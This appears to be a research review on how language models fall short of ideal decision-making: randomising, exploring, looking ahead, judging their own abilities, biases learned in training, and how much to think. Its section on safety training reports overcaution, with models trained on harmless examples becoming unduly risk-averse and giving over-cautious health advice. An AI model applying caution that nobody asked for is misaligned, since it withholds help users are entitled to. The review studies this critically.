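Foster separated the ability to randomise from the choice of strategy by telling the models to pick one letter with a stated probability, such as a quarter. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini 3.8 Flash always picked the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same pattern in eight earlier models. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, those models answered "0" almost every time. In a gene-matching problem, five models correctly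 worked out that they should answer "A" 40% of the time but almost never gave that answer.

The program that samples tokens supplies randomness, but it can produce a 40% chance of "A" only if the model gives "A" a probability of 40% when it answers. A model that reasons in writing tends to settle on an answer before then. In Foster's test, reasoning doubled the average error of the open model Qwen3.8, from 9 to 18 percentage points. Raising the temperature doesn't fix this, because it flattens the probabilities whatever the target is. Even the highest setting hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in Yang and Zhang's test. Yang and Zhang suggest that training on problems with one correct answer teaches models to give the most likely answer every time. If this is right, the failure is partly a learned bias, but they didn't test the explanation.

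With a target of 50%, showing the models their own earlier choices led five of the six to switch letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. If a model did this while playing matching pennies for $1 a round, an opponent who always expected a switch would be right at least 80% of the time and win at least 60 cents a round on average.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, the average error fell from 15–19 points to 1–3 points, about what chance alone would produce. The tool helped less in the game. The table shows how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn after studying half of a model's replies, averaged over both roles and all prizes.

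| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 7% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma 4 remained exploitable, largely because it drew a number in only 7% of decisions when Row had a larger prize, compared with 98% when the game was symmetric. In every reply Foster read from the runs without the tool, Gemma 4 had worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. A random-number generator therefore overcomes a model's inability to randomise, but only if the model decides to use it. The test didn't include the laboratories' strongest models, which may make that decision better.

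### Exploring

Anyone who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs has to use some of those choices to learn which option is better. Suppose one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%. An agent that stays with the worse one for 1,000 tries can expect 500 successes, 100 fewer than with the better one. If it first tries each option 100 times and then keeps the one with the better record, it loses 10 expected successes during the test and picks the better option about 92% of the time. Its total expected loss over the 1,000 tries, including the times it picks wrongly, is about 16.

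A standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each option a score and takes the highest:

score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tries and n is the number of times the agent has tried this option. After 50 tries, an option tried 48 times with an average of 0.6 scores about 1.0, while one tried twice with an average of 0.5 scores about 2.5, so UCB chooses the second option next.

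Early language models often failed to do anything like this. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) found many runs of 100 rounds in which a model never returned to the best option after the first few rounds. Playing for longer wouldn't have helped, because a model can't learn that an option is better without trying it. In some set-ups, the model instead kept spreading its choices evenly and never settled on one option.

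Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024. The models had 50 tries at choosing among ten buttons. On average, the smallest model tried four of the buttons and the two larger ones tried six or seven, with hardly any new ones after the tenth try. They had settled on whichever button had given the best rewards so far, which is called a greedy strategy. The smallest model also copied the choices in its own history. When one button appeared there many times, the model chose it 96% of the time, even if its rewards were poor. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

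The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still took the greedy action. GPT-4 had shown a similar gap between reasoning and action in the Battle of the Sexes. Schmied and colleagues then trained their models further by rewarding them for the results of their choices. After this training, the models explored more and their actions matched their reasoning more often, although they still explored less well than they could have.

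The problem also appears when agents choose whom to work with. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate tasks to either a better or a worse partner. Over 30 runs, each agent tended to pick the same partner in nearly every round, and in many runs that partner was the worse one. The UCB algorithm mostly chose the better partner and occasionally tried the other.

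Settling too early looks more like a learned tendency, which training can weaken, than a result of too little computing power. UCB takes only a little arithmetic, and a model that can run code could use a short program to make the choice.

### Looking ahead

Guo's thesis also proposes a formal model of limited foresight, which uses two numbers to describe an agent. The first, k\*, is how many steps ahead the agent evaluates correctly. The second, ε, is the highest probability that it fails to choose the best strategy it can see within that range. The model sets no limit on the agent's mistakes beyond k\* steps.

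An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can miss larger rewards later. Suppose an agent that looks two steps ahead can take $1 now or start on a path that pays $10 at the third step. It takes the $1 because the $10 is beyond its horizon. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H/(k + 1), where H is the length of the task and k is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. In a 30-step task, increasing k from 2 to 5 reduces this ratio from 10 to 5. The worst case places the important rewards just beyond the agent's horizon, so the proof doesn't show how far ahead any real model looks.

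Guo's results also don't show where the models' foresight ended. In the thesis, Guo sets k\* at 2 and then estimates ε from 500 game situations, with results from 0.127 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.220 for Mixtral 8x22B. These two models date from 2024, and GPT-4, which was also tested, dates from 2023. To find the limit of their foresight, Guo would have had to vary the depth of the games and look for the point at which errors became common.

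The thesis also claims to prove that Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, which are designed to make honest bidding the best strategy, fail for language models because a model's valuations can change with the prompt. But the proof reverses the sign of the payment. When one item is for sale, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a model values the item at $3 and its rival bids $7. If the model bid $8, it would win, pay $7 and lose $4. Under Guo's formula, the winner receives $7 instead of paying it, so the same bid would earn $10. With the correct sign, the model's best strategy is to bid its valuation at the time, even if a different prompt would change that valuation. The error doesn't affect the thesis's definition of limited foresight.

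Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tried to measure foresight directly. Language models played four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, and GPT-5 extracted every move and reply that a model considered in its written reasoning. The 14 models whose complete reasoning was recorded looked 1.78 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had estimated that people look four to six moves ahead.

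Even the deeper moves that the models wrote out seemed to have little influence on their choices. Chen and colleagues compared two ways to predict a model's choice. One scored only the position right after each candidate move, and the other worked back from the end of every line the model had written out. The short-sighted method predicted better for every model they could fit. On turns where the two predictions differed and one was correct, the short-sighted method was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times. Deleting paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the shallow part influenced the move most.

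The comparison with people is indirect, because researchers inferred human depth from choices, while Chen and colleagues inferred the models' depth from their text. A model may also look ahead without writing it down. A score for the next position can include some foresight, since threats such as three in a row count towards it. The main analysis left out proprietary models because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

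*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence against a fixed limit. Its games require a set number of rounds of reasoning about the other player, and most models reached that depth in both their reasoning and their actions. Thinking about what another player expects is different from searching through moves on a board, so the results can both be right. Together they suggest that k\* depends on the task, so a single value for all language models would be misleading. A search program can supply the missing foresight in a board game, but it helps less when nobody can write down the rules or list the possible consequences.

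### Knowing what it can do

An agent can choose well given its beliefs and still lose money because the beliefs are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, with a record of its earlier results, and could fulfil about half of them. Before accepting or declining each contract, it estimated its chance of success. A model with perfect self-knowledge would earn $4.50 on average, while one that accepted everything would earn nothing.

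All the models were overconfident, and remained so after nine contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made a profit of about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, became hardly any better at telling which tasks it could do, but by the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers. Its estimates were good enough for this selectivity to raise its profits.

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions maximised expected utility given the models' own estimates. They looked for a threshold p at each level of profit w, such that the model accepted when its estimate was above p and declined when it was below. At the threshold, the two choices should be equally good:

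p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

If u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and the threshold is always 60%, then u(−1) = −1.5 and u(2) ≈ 1.67. Losing the first dollar therefore lowers utility by 1.5, while winning the first dollar raises it by 1 and winning a second raises it by only about 0.67. The fitted curves all rose with profit and showed risk aversion, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models were approximately rational.

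The rising curves are no evidence for this. Rearranging the equation gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

The fraction is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the method would have produced a rising curve from any thresholds in that range. The better evidence is that most of the models' decisions were consistent with their thresholds. But a model that accepts nearly every contract will fit a very low threshold whatever its estimates are. The models also gave their estimate and decision in the same reply, which may have made the two agree more closely.

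The risk aversion may come partly from the prompt, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about. Caution was useful in this experiment because it can offset overconfidence. If all of a model's estimates are 20 points too high, accepting contracts only above an estimated 70% chance of success leads to the same decisions as using accurate estimates with a risk-neutral threshold of 50%. A model that looks too cautious by its own estimates can therefore earn more than one that follows them exactly. A model that accepts a contract because it estimates a 70% chance of success expects to earn 40 cents, but if its real chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average.

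The contract experiment ran with reasoning switched off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. Another experiment used 499 longer software tasks and included reasoning models. After each step, each model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The reasoning models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged their chances no more accurately than the other models did, and all the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

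When Barkan and colleagues asked for estimates on single tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, so current ones may do better. Tools help with part of the problem. An agent that can run tests on its program doesn't have to guess whether it works, but it still has to decide whether to take the contract before there is a program to test.

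## Which departures come from biases learned in training?

Training can bias a model towards a wrong answer even when it has enough computation to find the right one. Next-word prediction favours answers that are common in text, and that text reflects people's attitudes to risk. Post-training can make a model more cautious or bring it closer to maximising expected value, depending on what the developers reward. There is stronger evidence that models favour answers common in text than that safety training makes them risk-averse.

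### Probable text and correct answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that next-word prediction should leave a bias even in tasks with only one correct answer. A model learns to estimate how probable each output is, given an input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input. The second is how common the output is as text, whatever the input. If only one output fits, the first factor is zero for all the others, so it shouldn't matter how common they are. But a trained network estimates that factor imperfectly and gives wrong outputs a small value instead of zero, so a wrong output can be rated most probable if it is common enough.

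Suppose a model has to decode a message. The correct sentence scores 0.9 for fit and a near miss scores 0.01. If the two sentences are equally common, the correct one gets about 99% of the probability they share. But if the near miss is 1,000 times as common, the correct one gets only 0.9 / (0.9 + 10), or about 8%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models computed fit and frequency separately, not that they actually do.

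"Embers of Autoregression" (2023) tested GPT-4 on a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words, although the steps are the same. In one unusual message, it decoded "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users". Lack of practice with rare words probably explains only part of the gap, because the gap was smaller when GPT-4 had to encode sentences, with 21% accuracy for ordinary sentences and 11% for unusual ones.

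Familiar tasks were also easier than unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. A model with this weakness could miscalculate the expected value of an unusual gamble even if it handles textbook examples well.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letter of each word, but it wrote far more reasoning when using the second letter, which is the less familiar task. Extra reasoning therefore made up for the bias in forming acronyms but not in decoding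 messages.

These results show the direction of the bias in models from 2023 and 2024, but they don't measure its size in current models. A model that can run a few lines of code can also avoid the problem, because the program's output doesn't depend on how natural the decoded sentence sounds.

### Human preferences in human text

Because pretraining text describes people's choices, a model can learn human preferences and errors along with language. Ku and colleagues describe two examples. GPT-4's probability estimates for related events broke the rules of probability in much the same way people's do. Language models, like people, also tend to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, even though validity doesn't depend on believability.

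Resemblance alone doesn't show which stage of training produced a bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning models with different patterns of bias on each other's instruction data. If a bias comes from the instruction data, it should follow the data to the new model, and if it comes from pretraining, it should stay with the original model. The experiments also varied the randomness in training to see how much it affected the biases. The paper's conclusion is that the biases come from pretraining and that fine-tuning can alter them.

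Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. They gave each model the history of a game between a person and a language model, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the person's next move. The data covered 10,050 decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

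The result reversed for one-off games and choices between lotteries. The post-trained models won about four times as often as the base models in the games and twice as often with the lotteries. Their predictions for the one-off games were also closer to the Nash equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions from what people do towards what they ought to do. This shift makes predictions more accurate when people follow the theory fairly closely, but less accurate when they retaliate or return favours over many rounds.

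Post-training also tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer answers, which could make it worse at predicting varied human behaviour. This concentration alone wouldn't explain why the post-trained models did better on one-off choices. A model can predict people's choices without making the same choices itself, so the study doesn't show that base models play like people.

### Does human-looking caution have human-like causes?

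A model could copy people's cautious answers without reacting to risk as people do. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* tests this with the St. Petersburg game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value is

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

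which is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by supposing that each extra dollar matters less the more money someone has. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, for example, the game's certainty equivalent is just $4. A low bid is therefore compatible with expected utility theory.

The researchers asked 28 models, mostly with reasoning switched off, how much they would pay at most. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models named a finite amount, and the median was $10. Most models still named a finite amount when the prompt had them calculate the expected value first, so ignorance of the mathematics doesn't explain the low bids.

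The researchers then changed the game in four ways. In one version, the game stopped after 20 tosses, and 20 tails in a row paid 2²⁰ dollars, or about $1 million. This version has an expected value of $21, and the researchers classed 26 of the 28 models as bidding at that value. The original game never pays less than this version, because a player who throws 20 tails in the original goes on to win at least $2 million. Yet the published counts imply that at least 12 models offered $10 or less for the original game and more than $10 for the shortened one, which no utility function that favours more money can explain.

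The simplest explanation is that these models bid the expected value when it is a finite number, and otherwise give an answer that sounds reasonable. The researchers don't claim to have found the cause, but they list training data, instruction tuning and safety policies among the possibilities.

In the second version, the models had $10,000 to spend on 100 plays, and 13 of them bid the maximum of $100 a play. A player who bid that much would lose money about 99 times in 100. The other two versions changed the player's wealth or job. When wealth rose from $100 to $10,000, only five models raised their bids moderately, as the researchers would expect of a person. Only six bid steadily more as the job changed from sorting farm produce to nursing to managing computer systems.

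The researchers took their standard for human-like behaviour from earlier literature rather than asking people the same questions. The standard is sometimes too strict. For example, it requires a lower bid when the game stops after 20 tosses, even though the chance of 20 tails is about one in a million. With logarithmic utility, the limit would lower the certainty equivalent by less than a thousandth of a cent, so a sensible person might well bid the same amount with or without it.

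Three of the Qwen models also had base versions. At temperature zero, the instruction-tuned version bid less than its base version in 25 of 48 comparisons and more in five. But tuning made the pattern of responses to the changes more human-like in only 10 of 42 cases, and left it in the same category in 30. So in this one family, tuning made the bids look more cautious more often than it made the models react to risk more like people.

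### How rewards change a starting tendency

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rewards them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Too much of this can spoil the model's writing or teach it to exploit faults in the scoring, so developers may subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, the training then aims to maximise

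J = sum of π(x) × r(x) − β × sum of π(x) × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer x, π(x) is the new probability and r(x) is the reward. The second sum is the divergence between the two models. It is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof that the best possible set of probabilities, or policy, is

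π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to give r(x) = β ln(π\*(x) / π₀(x)) + β ln Z, and substitute it into J. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

J = β ln Z − β × sum of π(x) × ln(π(x) / π\*(x))

The remaining sum is the divergence from π\*, which is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. Since β ln Z is fixed, J is highest when π equals π\*.

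*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A habit from earlier training can prevail over a better answer if the evidence against it is too weak, as a common sentence can in the cipher task.

Suppose a starting model takes a sure $5 with probability 0.9 and a better gamble with probability 0.1. Training gives a reward of 0 for the sure amount and 1 for the gamble. If β is 0.5, the weight on the gamble is 0.1 × exp(2) ≈ 0.74 and the weight on the sure amount stays at 0.9. The trained model therefore gambles with probability 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.9), or about 45%. The table compares this policy with two alternatives.

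| Chance of gambling | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

Always gambling earns the highest reward, but the penalty is larger than that reward. If β is 0.1, the weight on the gamble becomes 0.1 × exp(10) ≈ 2,203, and the trained model gambles more than 99.9% of the time.

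At a temperature near zero, a model with a 45% chance of choosing the gamble would always take the sure amount, even though training rewarded only the gamble.

### Is the learned bias a form of bounded rationality?

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, arrived at the same formula from a theory of limited decision-makers. Their decision-maker starts with habitual probabilities p₀(x) and can change them in response to the utilities U(x), but changing them has a cost. The best compromise is

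p(x) proportional to p₀(x) × exp(βU(x))

The theory's β is the inverse of the β used in training, so a value of 0.5 in training corresponds to 2 in the theory. A high β in the theory means a small penalty for departing from habits. At zero, the decision-maker follows its habits, and as β grows, it approaches perfect maximisation. If all the options start out equally likely, the formula becomes logit quantal response.

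Ortega and Braun derive the cost from three assumptions: it depends only on probabilities, the costs of successive steps add up, and reaching a less probable state costs more. They compare it to the work needed to push a gas molecule into part of a box, which increases as that part gets smaller. On this account, someone who picks the better option 45% of the time could be making the best use of limited resources.

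The penalty in training differs from the one in Ortega and Braun's model, which represents the information processing a decision-maker must do for each choice. Developers set the strength of the training penalty, β, and the penalty no longer applies when the finished model answers. Computing the probabilities for "gamble" and "sure" takes a single pass through the network, whichever answer comes out. A bias that remains because β was high therefore reflects the developers' choice of β, not how hard the problem is for the model.

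The reward may also differ from the utility of the choice. If human raters prefer cautious advice, a smaller penalty will make the model more cautious, even when the gamble would be better for the user.

Real training may not reach the optimum in the formula either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The formula also doesn't cover prompts that weren't used in training. All of a model's answers depend on the same network, so training on one subject can change its behaviour on another.

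### Does safety training make models cautious?

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found such a side effect. They fine-tuned five models from 2023 and 2024 to imitate harmless, helpful and honest answers, then tested the models' attitudes to risk. The full training set had only 178 examples, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb.

In one test, a model had $10 and could invest any part of it. Each dollar invested had a 67% chance of being lost and a 33% chance of winning $2.50, for an average gain of 15.5 cents. A risk-neutral investor would invest all $10. Mistral 7B invested $5.65 on average before the fine-tuning and $1.05 afterwards. When it had $100, the average fell from $58.75 to nothing. Mistral also became more cautious in the other tests, including one that asked it to divide money between shares and government bonds.

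Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in scores on ethical questions lowers risk-taking by 2% to 8%. They asked each model the same questions hundreds of times, but more answers can't make up for having only five models. The estimate may also depend heavily on Mistral, which started at around 50% on the ethical questions and became much more cautious, while GPT-4o already scored above 90% and hardly changed.

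Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models after telling them to love risk. The original Mistral invested $8.16 of its $10, while the version trained on all three qualities remained cautious and invested nothing. The version trained only on harmlessness invested $9.00, more than the original, so the prompt overrode its caution.

The fully trained version may have lost some of its ability to respond to instructions. In the test with shares and bonds, it scored shares 3.92 out of 10 when told to love risk and 3.61 when told to avoid it, while the original model scored them 7.23 and 3.56. The fully trained version's accuracy on a sentiment-recognition test also fell from 70% to 17%. Fine-tuning another copy of Mistral on a similar number of ethically neutral examples would help show whether the ethical content caused the change.

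The researchers also had the Mistral models read companies' conference calls and forecast investment on a scale from −1 to 1. The original model's forecasts averaged 0.124, and the fully trained model's averaged 0.001. The researchers interpret the lower average as excessive caution. However, both "no change" and "no information is provided" counted as zero, so the fully trained model may instead have answered "no information is provided" more often.

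Safety training doesn't always seem to have this effect. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested were risk-neutral. Most of the newest models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study also valued simple gambles at close to their expected value, although the Claude Opus models were more cautious. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to push choices towards expected value and may offset any caution from safety training. Developers rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to separate the two effects in a finished model.

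### Is trained caution a fault or part of the model's character?

Trained caution is an inductive bias, but people disagree about whether it is a fault. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* that it can be a fault in health advice. Advice to check for unlikely symptoms can feed the fears of someone with severe anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, even if it seems harmless. They also suspect that such advice sometimes protects the company more than the user. Their evidence is only illustrative, since they tested three models on 21 questions.

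Ouyang and colleagues write that risk aversion is neither right nor wrong, whereas people usually regard behavioural biases as departures from rationality. A developer could reasonably want a financial adviser that protects savings by default, even at some cost in expected returns. But Ouyang and colleagues warn that too much caution could lead firms to invest too little.

Whether a trait is a fault doesn't depend only on what the developers intended. Mistral's new caution about investments was probably a fault, since the fine-tuning examples were meant to make it harmless, helpful and honest, not to stop it investing. But a model can also apply an intended trait badly. An AI adviser can reasonably be careful with a stranger's pension and take more risk when an informed client asks for it. It is hard to defend caution that changes when someone rewords the same question, even if the developers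 wanted a cautious adviser.

Caution can also compensate for another fault, such as the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in their contract experiment. Training an overconfident model to be risk-neutral without correcting its estimates could make its decisions worse.

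## Does more thinking bring a model closer to the ideal?

More thinking usually makes a model's choices more consistent and its answers more accurate, but it takes time and money. An agent that makes the best use of its resources will therefore stop thinking while it still makes some avoidable mistakes. Models already write longer reasoning for harder problems. They do much worse when several problems share the same budget, although training can improve this.

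### When further thinking is worth its cost

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, use a definition from earlier work by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald:

value of computation = expected utility of the best choice after thinking − expected utility of the best choice now − cost of thinking

An agent should continue for as long as some further step of thinking has a positive value, and then act.

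Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each 1,000 tokens of thinking reduces the payoff by 0.05. A model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers now. Another 1,000 tokens would raise that chance to 70%, a net gain of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The next 1,000 would raise it only to 72%, a net change of 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03. The model should therefore stop after the first 1,000 tokens, even though it will still be wrong 30% of the time.

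Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too soon. If a third block of 1,000 tokens would raise the chance from 72% to 90%, the second and third blocks together would add 0.20 against a token penalty of 0.10, so the model should keep thinking. Thinking also has no value if it can't change the choice. If a risk-neutral model has already narrowed a gamble's value to between $9 and $11, working out the exact figure won't change its choice of the gamble over a sure $5.

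### Thinking and consistent choices

Tak and colleagues tested models on the four axioms of expected utility theory, with thinking switched on and off.

- Completeness: models compared the same two options in both orders, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow. An answer that changed with the order counted as a violation.
- Transitivity: models compared every pair in a set of three options, and a cycle counted as a violation.
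- Continuity: models chose between a sure $20 and a lottery between $30 and $10. The chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and a consistent model should switch to the lottery only once.
- Independence: models compared two lotteries, and then the same two after each had been mixed with a third. The preference shouldn't reverse.

Models of different families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often with thinking on. Switching thinking on and off isolates its effect better than Ge and colleagues' comparison of reasoning and conversational models, because those models also differed in their training.

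In the continuity and independence tests, however, the prompts told the models to maximise their monetary gain. Any model that follows this instruction and calculates expected values correctly will pass both tests, whatever it would have preferred without the instruction. The instruction also discourages the preference for certainty that leads people to violate independence in Allais's puzzle.

Without any such instruction, the small open model Qwen3-4B still followed expected value closely when it could think. It switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher, weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities and valued money in proportion to the amount. Other departures remained, such as a strong preference for a bet with a known 50% chance over one with the same prize and an unknown chance. One choice like this fits expected utility theory if the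 model treats the unknown chance as below 50%. The model would violate the theory only if it preferred the known odds both when betting on an event and when betting against it.

Qwen3-4B also gave lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the reverse of the human tendency. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful default to fair prices instead of prices that benefit them. If the model acted on such prices, a trader could buy a mug from it for $8, sell it back for $10 and repeat the trade.

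Thinking also strengthened the effect of induced emotion in experiments by Tak and colleagues. Without thinking, attempts to steer a model often changed its style more than its decisions. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to act like a person feeling fear, it almost never gambled, and with anger it gambled more, even when the sure amount was worth more than the gamble. Adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations had smaller and less reliable effects, and the model continued to respond to the odds.

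A model told to act afraid may stop gambling simply because it is following the instruction. Tak and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user wants it to act afraid. Thinking may therefore make a model better at pursuing whatever goal the prompt suggests, including a bad one.

The written reasoning doesn't always determine the choice, either. In one published example, Qwen3-8B had to say whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

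### Longer reasoning on harder problems

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue that models learn to use their resources sensibly without any reward for saving tokens. They gave four DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle showed the values (0 or 1) of 3 to 16 variables in several trials, along with the outcome of each trial. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a given rule, such as AND, where the outcome is 1 only if both variables are 1. The model had to find the pair. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

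A model could check each pair in turn against the trials, or go through the trials and cross out the pairs each one ruled out. Crossing out can shorten the search but requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs. The models mostly checked pairs one by one when there were few variables, and crossed pairs out more often as the number of variables grew. Another model, Kimi K2, classified the strategies, and its labels matched human labels for 86% of a test sample. The models' reasoning also grew longer as the puzzles grew. DeepSeek-R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate, while DeepSeek-V3 soon failed if it had to answer immediately.

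The exception was the XOR rule, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1. The Qwen models hardly ever crossed out pairs under this rule. Hu and colleagues consider this rational because a trial under XOR rules out fewer pairs than one under AND. But if each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a trial under XOR rules out about half of the wrong pairs. Under AND, an outcome of 1 rules out most of them but occurs only a quarter of the time, so the average trial rules out fewer than 40%. A better explanation may be that pairs are easier to eliminate under AND. When the outcome is 1, a model can discard every variable that was 0, whereas under XOR it has to keep track of pairs.

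A more serious problem for the argument is that the models faced no penalty for using tokens in this test. A solver that ignored its token use would also write more for a larger puzzle, because there is more to check. Hu and colleagues accept that longer reasoning might instead reflect difficulty keeping track of earlier steps. The size of the puzzle and the number of trials also predicted the choice of strategy only weakly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A stronger test would penalise token use and check whether models think less as the penalty rises.

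Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, distinguishes noticing that a problem is hard from deciding how much more work to put into it. Across 400 visual puzzles, reasoning models wrote more for puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. When people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted longer than failed ones, whereas among the models the failed attempts were longer. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the study can't show whether a model writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same one.

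A solver that stops when it finds an answer will run longest when it doesn't find one, so a long failed attempt isn't necessarily wasteful. Whether the solver should have stopped earlier depends on how likely a little more thinking was to help.

### Correcting errors and spoiling correct answers

Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured how often more thinking corrects or spoils an answer in two small open models working on mathematics problems. They paused the reasoning every 256 tokens, had the model answer at once, and compared this answer with the answers it gave after another 256 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the extra thinking corrected 26.6% of wrong answers and spoiled 1.4% of correct ones. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 18.9% and 1.9%.

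If q is the chance that Qwen3-8B's current answer is wrong, another 256 tokens change its chance of being right by

0.266q − 0.014(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 5%. At the earlier price of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, 256 tokens cost about 0.013, so the model should continue only when q is above about 10%. These rates are averages, and many of the wrong answers may have been wrong only because the model hadn't finished its working.

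Whether a model should keep thinking depends on how likely it is to correct a wrong answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be wrong. Suppose two answers each have a 50% chance of being wrong, but further thinking would correct the first 40% of the time if it were wrong, and the second only 5% of the time. The model should then use far more tokens on the first. How long a model had kept the same answer gave some indication of whether that answer would change. But when Chu and colleagues used signals like this to allocate tokens automatically, their programs mostly recognised wrong answers, and trying to predict which errors the model could correct added little.

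### Several problems on one budget

A model with several problems to solve should compare what more thinking would achieve on one with what the same tokens could achieve on another. Suppose another 1,000 tokens would raise its chance of answering one question correctly from 60% to 70%, or give it a 50% chance on a question it hasn't started. If the questions are worth the same, it should move on, even though it would have been right to continue had there been only one question.

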